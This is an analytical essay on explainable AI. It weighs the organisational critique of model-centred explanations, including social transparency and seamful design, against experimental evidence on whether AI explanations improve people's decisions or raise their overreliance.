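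Nearly three-quarters of the questions were about the model, its data or its performance, which supports algorithm-centred research more than its critics' arguments might suggest. The figure deserves somewhat less weight, however, because the questions came from designers at a single company, not from users, and some came up after the interviewer had shown the designers the categories.

A question can also fall into a category without getting a useful answer. One informant worked with sales forecasts for clothing, and LIME's explanation for why an item wouldn't sell was that it was boot cut. She wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold better. Another, who worked on supply chains, said users needed to know the reason for a predicted delay because it determined what they did next. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem.

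Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into four steps in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*. Designers first ask users what they would want to know from the system, why, and what a good answer would look like. They then group the questions and decide which matter most. Next they work with engineers to match each group to a technique. They might use SHAP or LIME to answer "why?" and a counterfactual method to answer "how could this come out differently?". Finally, they build a design, check it against what the users said they needed, and revise it.

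They tried this with a team building a model to predict medical emergencies, such as unplanned hospital admissions. Nine doctors and research nurses supplied 54 questions, between three and twelve each. The participant who asked the most wanted to know why a patient was at risk, which conditions the patients in the training data had, and why the developers had chosen that algorithm. She also asked what clinicians had done in the "success stories" among patients with the same risk profile.

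The process handles that last question badly. Liao and colleagues filed it under "how to be that", meaning how to get a different prediction. For this category, their guide suggests finding changes to the inputs that would alter the model's output, or showing similar cases that got a different prediction. But the clinician was asking which treatments had helped real patients. If the model counts past admissions, a patient with fewer of them would get a lower score, but a doctor can't change how many a patient has already had. Similar cases come closer to answering the clinician's question, provided that the system has a record of how each patient was treated. The guide's designers say it is only a suggestion. Still, a process that starts with people but then has to choose from a set of model explanations will tend to turn questions about the world into questions about the model.

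It is also hard to say how well the approach works elsewhere. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used the question bank to study users' needs empirically.

### The seller who lost the bid

*Expanding Explainability*, published by Ehsan, Liao and colleagues in 2021, is the best-known statement of the argument about organisations. It opens with a story about a pricing tool, loosely based on incidents that interviewees had described.

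A cloud software company has built and extensively tested a tool that recommends prices. One of the company's sellers, preparing a bid for a major financial institution, wonders why she should trust the recommended price. She goes through the technical explanations, which include visualisations of how the model decides and a description of how it reached this price, and they convince her that the recommendation is sound. She submits the bid, but the client turns it down and buys from a competitor.

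Ehsan and colleagues suppose that the model was highly accurate and its explanations were sound. The seller still lacked knowledge of her company and her client. She might have learned from how other sellers dealt with the same tool's recommendations. The client might have had a budget limit or a regulatory problem that the model didn't account for. A pandemic might have changed the market since the company trained the tool.

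The story is weak evidence because its writers chose the ending, but it does show how a person can understand a recommendation well and still be wrong to follow it. The question also changes during the story, from why the seller should trust the price to why the client refused it. A defender of algorithm-centred explanation can say that explainable AI only ever aimed to answer questions about the model, and that the rest is useful background.

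### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the argument behind the story runs roughly as follows:

1. Explanation is social. An explainer and a recipient work out a shared meaning, and what counts as a good explanation depends on what the recipient wants and believes.
2. Groups of people use most of the AI systems that matter. A seller has colleagues, a manager and a client, and their dealings with the system affect hers.
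3. These social and organisational factors strongly influence how people make sense of the system.
4. So researchers who draw the system boundary around the algorithm risk leaving out much of what makes a system understandable.

The first premise comes largely from Miller, and few people would dispute it. Ehsan and colleagues further infer that if the purpose of explaining is to help someone make sense of a situation, she may need to learn about something other than the model's internals, and sometimes what she doesn't know lies outside the system altogether.

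The second premise is plausible for the settings they discuss, such as sales teams, hospitals and security centres. They cite a study of organisations that use machine learning, in which people in different roles often interpreted a model together and compared their understanding of it. The premise fits less well when someone deals with a system alone, such as an applicant filling in a loan form on her phone.

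The weak point is the move between these two premises, because "social" means something different in each. In Miller's survey it mostly describes a conversation between an explainer and a recipient, while in the second premise it describes an organisation. Someone could accept that every explanation is a conversation and still hold that this one should be about the model. The robot planner of *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* works on that basis. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which is an empirical claim. Ehsan and colleagues support it mainly with interviews with 29 people who use, design or build AI systems.

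The conclusion is limited to a risk, and does not require every organisational fact to be in every explanation. Someone still has to decide where the wider boundary goes. The client's budget and the competitor's price both affected the result of the bid, and neither the seller nor her colleagues could have known the competitor's price.

### Agre and Ackerman

The method behind the argument comes from the AI researcher Phil Agre. Most of his colleagues modelled intelligence as abstract reasoning in the head. Agre thought this neglected how people act in a particular place with the things at hand, and he made such action the centre of a different kind of AI. In 1997 he set out the general approach, which he called critical technical practice.

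Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, describe a four-step method: identify a field's core assumptions, notice what they marginalise, bring that to the centre, and build technology around it. They find that explainable AI assumes explainability is a property of the model, which marginalises the person doing the interpreting. They ask where the "ability" in "explainability" lies, and suggest that it might arise between the person and the machine.

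Ehsan and Riedl give an example that anticipates the lost bid. An engineer must choose how much computing capacity her company should rent. If she rents too little, the company's services may crash, and if she rents too much, she wastes money. An AI system recommends a size and justifies it with data on past use. Ehsan and Riedl doubt that this technical explanation is enough to make her confident, since she will have to answer to several other teams. They suggest also showing her whether those teams approve of the recommendation, with something as simple as an upvote. They also propose an experiment in which one group would get only the technical explanation and another would get both.

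Critical technical practice is a good way to generate ideas like this one, but it can't show that they are right. Every research field leaves something out, usually for a reason, and noticing an omission doesn't establish that it matters. The experiment with the two groups would start to test whether this omission does.

The critique also draws on Mark Ackerman, who worked on software for groups and in 2000 described a gap between what people need socially and what designers know how to build. People constantly adjust what they reveal and to whom, mostly without thinking about it. A woman may tell a colleague about a job interview and keep it from her manager, then change her mind over lunch. Software that asks her to set such rules in advance will be either too crude or so detailed that she gives up on it. Ackerman thought understanding this gap was the central challenge for his field, and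 he didn't expect better engineering to close it soon.

Critics of explainable AI use the gap to argue that better algorithms won't give people all the understanding they need. But the gap is also a problem for the critics' own proposals. A seller may gather from a colleague's tone that last year's discount was a favour and that nobody should mention it to the client. If the company builds software to record the reasons for discounts, people will leave out reasons like this one.

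### The five abstraction traps

The third source, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), criticised researchers who tried to make machine learning fair by working on the model alone. Computer scientists routinely treat a component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore its surroundings. This is a sensible way to build software, but Selbst and colleagues argued that it goes wrong when the goal is social, and they named five traps that result.

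The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system that is supposed to meet a social criterion, such as fairness. *Science and Technology Studies*, an online explainer on the traps, illustrates it with judges who use a predicted risk of reoffending to decide whom to detain. The judge's decision, not the prediction, determines what happens to a defendant. Suppose a risk score is equally accurate for two groups, but judges tend to follow high scores for one group and overrule them for the other. The model would pass a fairness test, but the court would treat the two groups unequally.

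Selbst and colleagues describe three frames that a researcher could use here. The narrowest, the algorithmic frame, covers the model, its inputs and its outputs, and lets the researcher check how well the outputs match the labels in the data. The data frame also lets the researcher check whether the inputs and labels are biased. Only the sociotechnical frame includes the judge and the court, so a researcher would need it to notice that judges were treating the scores differently.

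The other four traps carry over to explanation fairly easily, here with invented examples from pricing:

- The portability trap is to assume that a tool made for one setting will suit another. A company sends its sales staff the chart that its developers use for debugging.
- The formalism trap is to treat a contested social idea as something that a formula can settle. Shapley's conditions fix how to divide the credit for a price, but they don't settle what a client will accept as a fair reason for raising it.
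- The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a new technology changes the people around it. Once sellers know that the company logs every recommendation they reject, they may stop rejecting them.
- The solutionism trap is to assume that the best answer is a technical one. The seller might have won the bid by ringing a colleague.

Selbst and colleagues trace all five traps to a failure to consider how technology and its social context are interconnected. Ehsan and colleagues apply this idea to explainable AI, and their third premise is essentially the framing trap with understanding in place of fairness. That substitution weakens the argument. Fairness in court depends on what happens to defendants, so an analysis of it has to include the judge. But a person can understand part of a system and benefit from it, as the developers who found a fault in a COVID-19 classifier did without studying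 any hospital.

### Showing what colleagues did

As their main remedy, Ehsan and colleagues propose social transparency, which means showing users what other people did with the system's past outputs, and why. They took the term from earlier research on how people who collaborate online become aware of each other's activity. To work out what a system should show, they ran four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. The participants came up with the "4W": who did what, when and why.

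Ehsan and colleagues then drew a mock-up of the pricing tool. At the top it had the recommended price of $100 and a chart of the inputs behind it, such as cost and quota. Beneath that came a count of the teammates who had received recommendations before and of those who had sold at the recommended price. Then came three past cases, each of which covered the four items:

- What: whether the seller accepted the recommendation, and whether the sale went through.
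- Why: a comment in the seller's own words.
- Who: the seller's name, picture and position.
- When: the date of the decision.

In one of these cases, a director had sold below cost to keep a customer. A new seller could learn from that entry that someone senior had set the recommendation aside, that the company puts a high value on keeping its customers, and that there is a person she can ask about it. Most of the 29 interviewees lowered their price after reading the entries.

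The three factual items resemble what designers of group software had long shown their users. The "why" is new, and it is the item most likely to fail because it depends on busy people writing honest comments that mainly help somebody else. An oncologist with a full clinic may not bother, and a seller who broke a rule to win a deal has good reason to be vague. Interviewees also worried about privacy and about copying the majority. The proposal could also fall into the solutionism trap, since it responds to a lack of contact between colleagues by adding a panel to their software.

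### Showing where the assumptions fail

Social transparency needs a history of use, which a new system doesn't have. The other remedy, seamful design, can begin earlier. The idea comes from mobile computing, where some researchers proposed showing the joins that designers usually try to hide to make a system feel seamless. For example, marking where wireless coverage ends would let people plan around it.

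In 2022 Ehsan, Liao and three others applied the idea of seams to explainable AI. They define a seam as a mismatch between what developers assumed when they built a system and the conditions in which people use it. They asked teams to imagine how a system might fail, work out which mismatch would cause the failure, and then decide which mismatches users should see.

One of the 29 interviewees in the earlier study, who worked in cybersecurity, described such a mismatch. Developers had trained his system on North American data, but his company also had clients in other countries, where the laws and the threats were different. A seamful design would show an analyst this mismatch when she handled an alert from one of those clients. She could then give the alert less weight or check it by hand. A feature attribution for the same alert might be accurate but not reveal the mismatch.

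This remedy requires less work from colleagues than the 4W does, because the development team supplies the information. However, it covers only mismatches that somebody has thought of. It also resembles practices that defenders of algorithm-centred work already accept, such as documenting a model's training data and known limits. The main difference is that seamful designers look for mismatches in how people will use the system as well as in the data, and try to show each one when it matters.

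### Incomplete, or the wrong aim?

The strong version of the critique is that explaining algorithms is the wrong aim and researchers should do something else, while the weak version is that it is a worthwhile aim but leaves a lot out.

Ehsan and colleagues hold the weak claim, although some of their language suggests the strong one. They write of "the poverty of algorithm-centered approaches" and call the neglect of organisations a blind spot, but their mock-up keeps the chart of inputs at the top of the screen. They also suggest keeping the technical and organisational parts of an explanation visibly separate, so that users know which they are trusting. Ehsan and Riedl also hold the weak claim, and write that the attention the field gives to models is "rightfully invested". So does Tim Miller, who treats finding a model's causes as one part of explaining it.

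In the IBM interviews of 2020, a designer of a clinical decision tool came closest to making the strong claim. The designer said that explanations of the system's rationale amount to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it", and that doctors dislike them. In the designer's view, doctors already know how to choose a treatment and want help with everything that surrounds the choice. This is only one practitioner's view of one profession. Among researchers, Afroogh and colleagues come nearest to it, though even they would keep the techniques for developers. Selbst and colleagues criticise technical fixes more harshly than any of these, but they are writing about fairness research.

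The weak claim is so modest that almost nobody rejects it. Haufe and colleagues, who want more rigour in explaining models, accept a version of it. To have much force against algorithm-centred research, the critique needs a further claim, either that users would gain more from knowing what their colleagues did than from a more accurate account of the model, or that explainable AI, not managers and trainers, should supply that knowledge. Ehsan and colleagues clearly believe the second of these. They haven't compared the two kinds of information closely enough to establish the first, and they describe their study as formative rather than evaluative.

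## Do explanations of a model improve people's decisions?

Experiments can show how often a sound explanation leaves people no better off, which the fictional case of the seller who lost the bid can't. Since 2020, researchers have published more than a hundred experiments in which people make decisions with help from an AI system. In many of them, some participants also see an explanation of the system's advice.

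These experiments test the assumption that people who understand a model will make better decisions with it. A poor result would count against showing SHAP charts to sales staff, but not against using them to find faults in a model.

### The comparison that matters

To measure an explanation's effect, researchers would ideally compare four scores on the same task: people working alone, the AI alone, people with the AI's advice, and people with the advice and an explanation. That effect is the difference between the last two scores. If researchers only compare people who got explained advice with people who got no help, they may attribute to the explanation an improvement that came from the advice.

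People working with an AI can do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, so the AI's own score matters. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for combinations that outperform people alone, and "human-AI synergy" only for those that also outperform the AI alone.

The result is easy to misread even with all four scores. In an invented example, a loan officer decides 100 applications with advice from a model that is right about 80 of them. She then decides another 100, this time with an explanation for each recommendation. She finds the explanations reassuring and agrees with the model more often.

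| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice (80 cases) | 62 | 68 |
| Follows wrong advice (20 cases) | 8 | 14 |
| Agrees with the model | 70 | 82 |
| Decides correctly | 74 | 74 |

She now agrees with the model in 12 more cases. The model was right in six of them and wrong in the other six, so the number of correct decisions hasn't changed. Her overreliance, meaning the share of the model's wrong advice that she accepts, has risen from 40% to 70%. A lender that tracked only acceptance would count the 12 extra agreements as a success.

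A rise in accuracy can mislead too. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the advice is right, *p* how often she follows right advice and *q* how often she follows wrong advice. When there are only two options, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, so

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,p + (1-a)(1-q)$$

Suppose an explanation makes an officer more likely to accept both right advice (*p*) and wrong advice (*q*), by the same amount *d*. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, her accuracy changes by (2*a* − 1)*d*. With *a* = 0.8 and *d* = 10 percentage points, she goes from 74 correct decisions in 100 to 80 without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. She would also get 80 right by accepting every recommendation without reading it. To show that explanations improve people's judgment, an experiment therefore has to report separately how people respond to right and wrong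 advice.

### What the pooled experiments show

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each effect with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. Conventionally, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74), but they did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (*g* = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07).

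Whether people and an AI did better together than either did alone depended a lot on which was better at the task. In one set of experiments, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people managed 55%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI's advice.

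AI explanations made no significant difference to augmentation or synergy, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to pay less attention to explanations. Their finding does not justify that advice, because their test compared conditions from experiments that also differed in task, participants and type of AI. Results across the experiments also varied enormously, so an average near zero could include some explanations that helped and others that did harm. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that explanations might work with some types of AI and not others, but they had too few studies to check.

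Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for such a split in the same 74 papers by checking whether participants had any chance to learn when the AI was reliable. They mostly had no such chance. A typical experiment ran for a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

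When people got explanations but no feedback, the person and model together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, from 148 effect sizes). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was 0.30, but it came from only 24 effect sizes and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can find out how far to trust them.

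None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so other features of those studies may explain the difference. Good feedback is also scarce in many of the jobs this research is about. A loan officer may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and she never learns whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. Berger and colleagues themselves warn that delayed or noisy feedback hinders learning.

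### Judging the price of a used car

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), a more recent experiment, did separate right from wrong advice. Its participants were 240 adults in Germany and Austria with experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high, and three independent experts determined the right answers. All participants got advice from GPT-5.1, a language model, which was right for 75% of the listings. Half of them also read its short written explanations.

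People given explanations were right about 2.9 percentage points more often. The result narrowly passed the one-sided test that the researchers had registered in advance (*p* = 0.025). The gain came from people following right advice more often, with the rate rising from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which they rejected wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

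Putting these figures into the formula gives 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or a gain of about 2.9 points. People gained by agreeing more often with an adviser that was usually right, and there was no sign that they got better at catching its errors. The most accurate of the four groups reached 66.9%, while accepting all the advice would have given an average of 75%. Across the experiment, participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those rejections were mistakes.

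Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two more assessments by the same AI, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. They chose the listings so that the final advice was equally accurate whether or not these assessments agreed. Participants still took agreement as a sign that the advice was correct. Seeing the separate assessments made them follow correct advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) and reject wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%).

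The experiment has two limits as a test of explainable AI. It had no group working without AI, so we can't tell how much the advice itself helped. And the explanations were GPT-5.1's arguments for its answers. Nobody checked whether these arguments described how it had reached the answers, so they may not have helped participants understand the model.

Still, the result fits an older pattern. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis that found a benefit from AI advice but no further benefit from explaining it. More surprisingly, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) found that people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes than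 people who couldn't.

Changing the style of the explanation doesn't seem to help much either. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people judged claims with a language model's help. The type of explanation made no detectable difference to overreliance, even though one type was meant to convey the model's uncertainty. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only an AI's predictions did better than the AI. The share was about the same among those who also saw neutral explanations and lower among those who saw explanations written to persuade, though this analysis was exploratory.

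### Pattern puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the clearest exception in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They ran two experiments with puzzles about finding the missing panel of an abstract pattern, and a third with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: on their own, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer, then was 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not. The experiment may understate what explanations can do, because people always saw them last, after committing to an answer twice.

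The second experiment avoided that problem by giving each form of help to a different group of 20 people. Cohen and colleagues picked puzzles so that the AI got about six out of ten right. People working alone got 24.6% right, and those with any form of AI help got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding written explanations, heat maps or probabilities for each possible answer made no significant difference compared with showing the AI's answer alone.

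The LSAT experiment also had 20 people per group and an AI that was right about six questions in ten, but the results were very different:

| Help with LSAT questions | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
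| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the AI's own explanations followed good advice more often and also corrected more of the bad advice, which more agreement alone can't explain. They were also the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%. People who read expert-written explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues' earlier study, did only seven points better than people who saw only the AI's answer.

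This is the best recent result for explanations, and the effect is large, but the study needs repeating. Each group had only twenty people. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for the correction of errors, so at least one is probably a mistake, although the percentages in the table are consistent with one another. Even the most successful group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

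### Clinicians

Professionals might use explanations better than people recruited online. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 medical studies of AI advice that came with explanations. The explanations generally made clinicians more trusting and more confident in their diagnoses, and often increased their mental effort. The typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. Trust and confidence are also poor measures of accuracy, as the pattern puzzles showed.

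Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger study, in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure, some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Afroogh and colleagues report that biased advice with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and that the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the bias. Bad advice can therefore do serious harm even when it comes with an explanation. We can't tell from this figure whether the explanations added to the harm, because Afroogh and colleagues don't give the accuracy of clinicians who saw the same biased advice without them.

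Another approach is to hide the AI's advice until people have made up their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tests a rule that collects a person's judgment and the AI's independently. If the two judgments agree, that is the answer, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie. The study compares this rule with explained AI advice and concludes that combining independent judgments makes decisions more accurate. Part of the rule's advantage may come from the second person's extra labour.

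### Why are the effects so weak?

Post hoc explanations, such as those from SHAP and LIME, probably failed to help partly because they were unfaithful, since people can hardly be expected to judge a model better after reading a wrong description of it. Defenders of algorithm-centred research could welcome this explanation, because better methods would fix the problem. But unfaithfulness can't explain why participants overlooked the mistakes of a readable model, since they were looking at the model itself. It also doesn't easily explain the LSAT result, where the most useful explanations were arguments that a language model wrote for its answers, and nobody established that these arguments described how the model had reached those answers.

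An explanation's unfaithfulness to the model also matters less if people barely take in its content. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted empty placebo explanations about as much as genuine ones. This suggests that an explanation can gain trust mainly by making the system seem competent.

Another possible reason for these results is that the tasks are artificial. Mishra and colleagues paid participants a fixed £2.50, so nobody lost money by misjudging a car. Researchers also tend to choose cases so that the AI is wrong often enough to study, whereas someone at work may see an error once a month. The missing feedback that Berger and colleagues describe is another artificial feature. These differences limit how far the results apply to real jobs, but explanations wouldn't necessarily work better there. Professionals have expertise and care about the outcome, yet the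 explanations did not help the clinicians spot a biased model.

Critics from human-computer interaction are more likely to blame designers who ignored the user. Afroogh and colleagues describe a heat map that highlights a lesion on a mammogram. The radiologist has already found the lesion and is trying to decide whether to take a biopsy, so even a perfectly accurate heat map doesn't help her decide.

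That example is convincing, but the general remedies have had mixed results. Tim Miller's survey suggested that people want explanations that are contrastive and selective. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked laypeople to rate six styles of explanation in written scenarios such as a refused loan. Overall, contrastive explanations were neither the most preferred nor the easiest to understand, and ratings depended on the person and the situation. Because participants gave opinions about imaginary decisions, the study provides little evidence about whether explanations make people's decisions more accurate.

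*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) comes closer to a test, because experts helped to design the system. Users welcomed its explanations but did not accept significantly more or less of its advice, and their confidence didn't change. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to decide on. Reading the explanation seems to have partly replaced checking the plan. The study attributes the results to the prototype, whose explanations were not prominent or concise enough. That is possible, but the same could be said of almost any disappointing design.

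Explanations may help only when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) made this case in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, arguing that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of catching an error. Someone given a route through a maze can trace it in a few seconds and notice if it runs through a wall. A loan officer who reads that debts added nine points to the applicant's risk score has no comparable way to check whether the applicant will repay.

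This fits the contrast between the LSAT and the used cars. Everything needed to answer an LSAT question is on the page, so a reader can follow the AI's argument and look for the faulty step. An argument that €14,000 is reasonable for a car of that age and mileage may sound fine, but checking it requires market knowledge the reader may not have. The pattern puzzles fit less clearly. Everything needed to solve them is also on the page, but matching a verbal description to the shapes may take nearly as much work as solving the puzzle.

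This last interpretation is the most promising, but it depends on a contrast between tasks that differ in many ways. The explanations also came from different language models.

If people skip checking the AI's advice because it takes effort, a designer can make skipping harder. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested interfaces that made people think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. People overrelied on the AI less with these interfaces than with ordinary explanations. But the interfaces took more effort to use, and people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

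### Verification instead of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the weak results. They think users need reliable outputs more than explanations, and that experts should establish this reliability by testing. They compare this to medicine. Doctors have safely prescribed acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades because clinical trials showed that it works, even though they don't fully understand how. Patients in turn rely on doctors and pharmacists they already trust.

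For AI, they propose standard tests in each field, expert panels that review predictions, certificates that record how a system performed under controlled conditions, and audit trails that track its accuracy in use. Experts would also work with developers while a system is being built and check its recommendations afterwards. A layperson would then rely on the system because a qualified person had verified it.

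*Beyond Explainable AI* makes a narrower criticism than its title suggests. Afroogh and colleagues object to using post hoc explanations of complex models to win or adjust the trust of end users, including doctors and other experts outside AI. They exclude readable models from the criticism. They would also keep LIME, SHAP and mechanistic interpretability for developers who are debugging a model, steering its behaviour or assessing its safety. They call this "model-centered interpretability" and mainly want people to stop presenting its results as reasons for real-world decisions. Someone who defended explainable AI only as a way to help developers could accept nearly all of this criticism.

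Part of their case is logical. Like Rudin, they argue that a complete explanation would make the black box unnecessary. They add that a partial explanation needs a third model to explain how it relates to the first, then a fourth, and so on. This second claim is unconvincing, because a partial explanation such as the £45,000 counterfactual needs only a test, not another model.

The empirical part of Afroogh and colleagues' argument is stronger, but they overstate it when they write that explanations demonstrably impair judgment. The pooled experiments show no clear average effect in either direction, while the used-car study found a slight gain and the LSAT study a large one. Their main citation for impairment is Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiment, which tested readable models, a kind that Afroogh and colleagues exclude from their argument. Their position paper reports no experiment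 of its own, so it offers no evidence that users would do better under verification.

Certifying a system also doesn't establish whether it is right in a particular case. A loan officer may know from a certificate that the model is right 80% of the time, but she can't know from it whether the applicant in front of her is in the other 20%. An expert who has to check each recommendation faces the same problem as the participants in these experiments, and the clinicians who saw biased predictions show that expertise doesn't always solve it. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge some drawbacks of expert review, which could become a bottleneck, import the biases of a profession, or give powerful interests control over who may certify what.

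Their central point still holds despite these objections. Many users need to know whether an output is right, and explaining how the model works is at best an indirect way to help them find out. But explaining and verifying are not alternatives when an explanation makes the answer easier to check, as it seems to have done with the LSAT.

### Results that would separate the readings

Researchers could work out how much an explanation could have helped before blaming users or designers for a weak result. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) does this by estimating how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the same information. It applies the method to two earlier studies. In one, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the explanations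 hardly helped. They contained little information about the right answer that people didn't already have, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from them.

Where there is room to improve decisions, an experiment could independently vary how faithful explanations are to the model and how easy they are to check. Some participants would see accurate explanations and others inaccurate ones. Within each group, some explanations would point to evidence that the participant could check in a few seconds, and the rest would not. The experiment would measure whether participants reject more of the wrong advice without also rejecting more of the right advice.

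If the problem is that explanations are unfaithful to the model, accurate ones should help people catch errors even when checking is slow. If the problem is that checking takes too much effort, explanations that point to checkable evidence should help even when they misdescribe the model, and accurate ones that offer nothing to check should help little. The second outcome would be a problem for algorithm-centred research, because an explanation could then improve decisions without describing the algorithm accurately.

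The other interpretations need different comparisons. To test whether artificial tasks are the problem, researchers could give the same cases and explanations to professionals and to people recruited online, and assign feedback at random in both groups. If the explanations are badly designed, ones that answer the questions users asked should improve decisions more than standard ones on the same task. To test the argument for verification, researchers would need a group that gets no explanation but has a certificate of the model's accuracy, or time to check each case independently. If that group catches as many errors as people with the best explanations, Afroogh and colleagues would have the evidence they now lack.

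All of these experiments would need many participants. With 240, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect a difference in accuracy of 3.7 percentage points or more between people with and without explanations, but the difference they found was only 2.9 points. A change in how people handle wrong advice is even harder to detect, because only four of each participant's 16 listings came with wrong advice.

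## Does what people need to know lie outside the model?

In most of the laboratory experiments, people judged car prices or answered logic questions with no colleagues to consult and no employer to hold them accountable. The experiments can therefore show that explaining a model often adds little to its advice, but not whether information about colleagues or an employer would add more. Evidence on that comes mainly from interviews and from workplaces that already use an AI tool.

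"Needing" information can mean asking for it, making an effort to get it, or deciding better once one has it. Most of the workplace evidence is about what information people ask for and use, with very little on whether it improves their decisions.

### Twenty-nine people and a $100 price

The best-known figures come from 29 interviews that Ehsan and colleagues held by video. Eight of the interviewees were sellers, and most of the rest designed, built or used AI tools in cybersecurity or healthcare. Each played a salesperson pricing access-management software for an invented client. They saw the top of a pricing mock-up, which showed the AI's price of $100 and a chart of its inputs, then set their own price and rated their confidence in it out of 10. The interviewer then showed them past decisions by the salesperson's colleagues and asked for a final price and confidence rating.

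| | After the AI's price and chart | After the colleagues' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Standard deviation of prices | $57.20 | $15.80 |
| Mean confidence (out of 10) | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Of the 29 people, 26 lowered their price and 24 became more confident. Ehsan and colleagues think the extra information helped people price more cautiously. But they write that they didn't design the study to measure effects, and the figures can't show that the final prices were better.

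The study had no control group. Everyone saw the colleagues' decisions only after committing to a price. Some people might have lowered a hasty first quote anyway, or guessed what the interviewer hoped to see.

The scenario also had no correct price. Suppose the software costs $60 to provide. A sale at $100 then earns $40, and a sale at $73.80 earns $13.80. On this sale alone, the lower price is better only if it makes the client at least 2.9 times as likely to buy, which is impossible if the client already had a 35% chance of buying at $100. Keeping the client for later sales might still justify a discount, but the scenario didn't include enough information to tell.

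The content of the entries favoured lower prices. One recorded the director's sale below cost, and another mentioned the pandemic. If the director had written that discounts had ruined the year's profits, people would presumably have raised their prices.

The spread of prices also fell. People still disagreed widely about what to charge after seeing the AI's recommendation and its explanation, but they mostly agreed after reading the same three entries. Their colleagues' decisions clearly influenced them, but prices would have converged whether people had learned something useful or had copied what they read. Their higher confidence doesn't show which happened, since explanations of the pattern puzzles also raised confidence without raising accuracy.

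### What people already did

The interviewees' accounts of their own jobs are better evidence than their reactions to the mock-up. One senior seller said his company's pricing tool gave him a confidence level and "gibberish that the engineers will understand". He could use the tool only because other sellers had told him about the client. Another interviewee directed a security operations centre, where analysts handle alerts about possible attacks. He said the safest response even to a perfect AI was often to do nothing, because nobody told his analysts what was going on elsewhere in the company and one change could have effects they couldn't foresee.

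Some teams had built their own remedies. One security team kept a timeline of false alarms by hand. A data scientist at a security centre said he and his colleagues messaged each other to ask what people had done with the AI's alerts. Oncologists took difficult cases to a tumour board, a meeting where specialists agree on a treatment. These people already saw the need to know what their colleagues thought, since they were spending time finding out.

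However, Ehsan and colleagues advertised for people whose AI systems had several users, and preferred systems where several people shared the decisions. Their interviews therefore can't show how common such systems are, or what someone who uses an AI alone needs to know.

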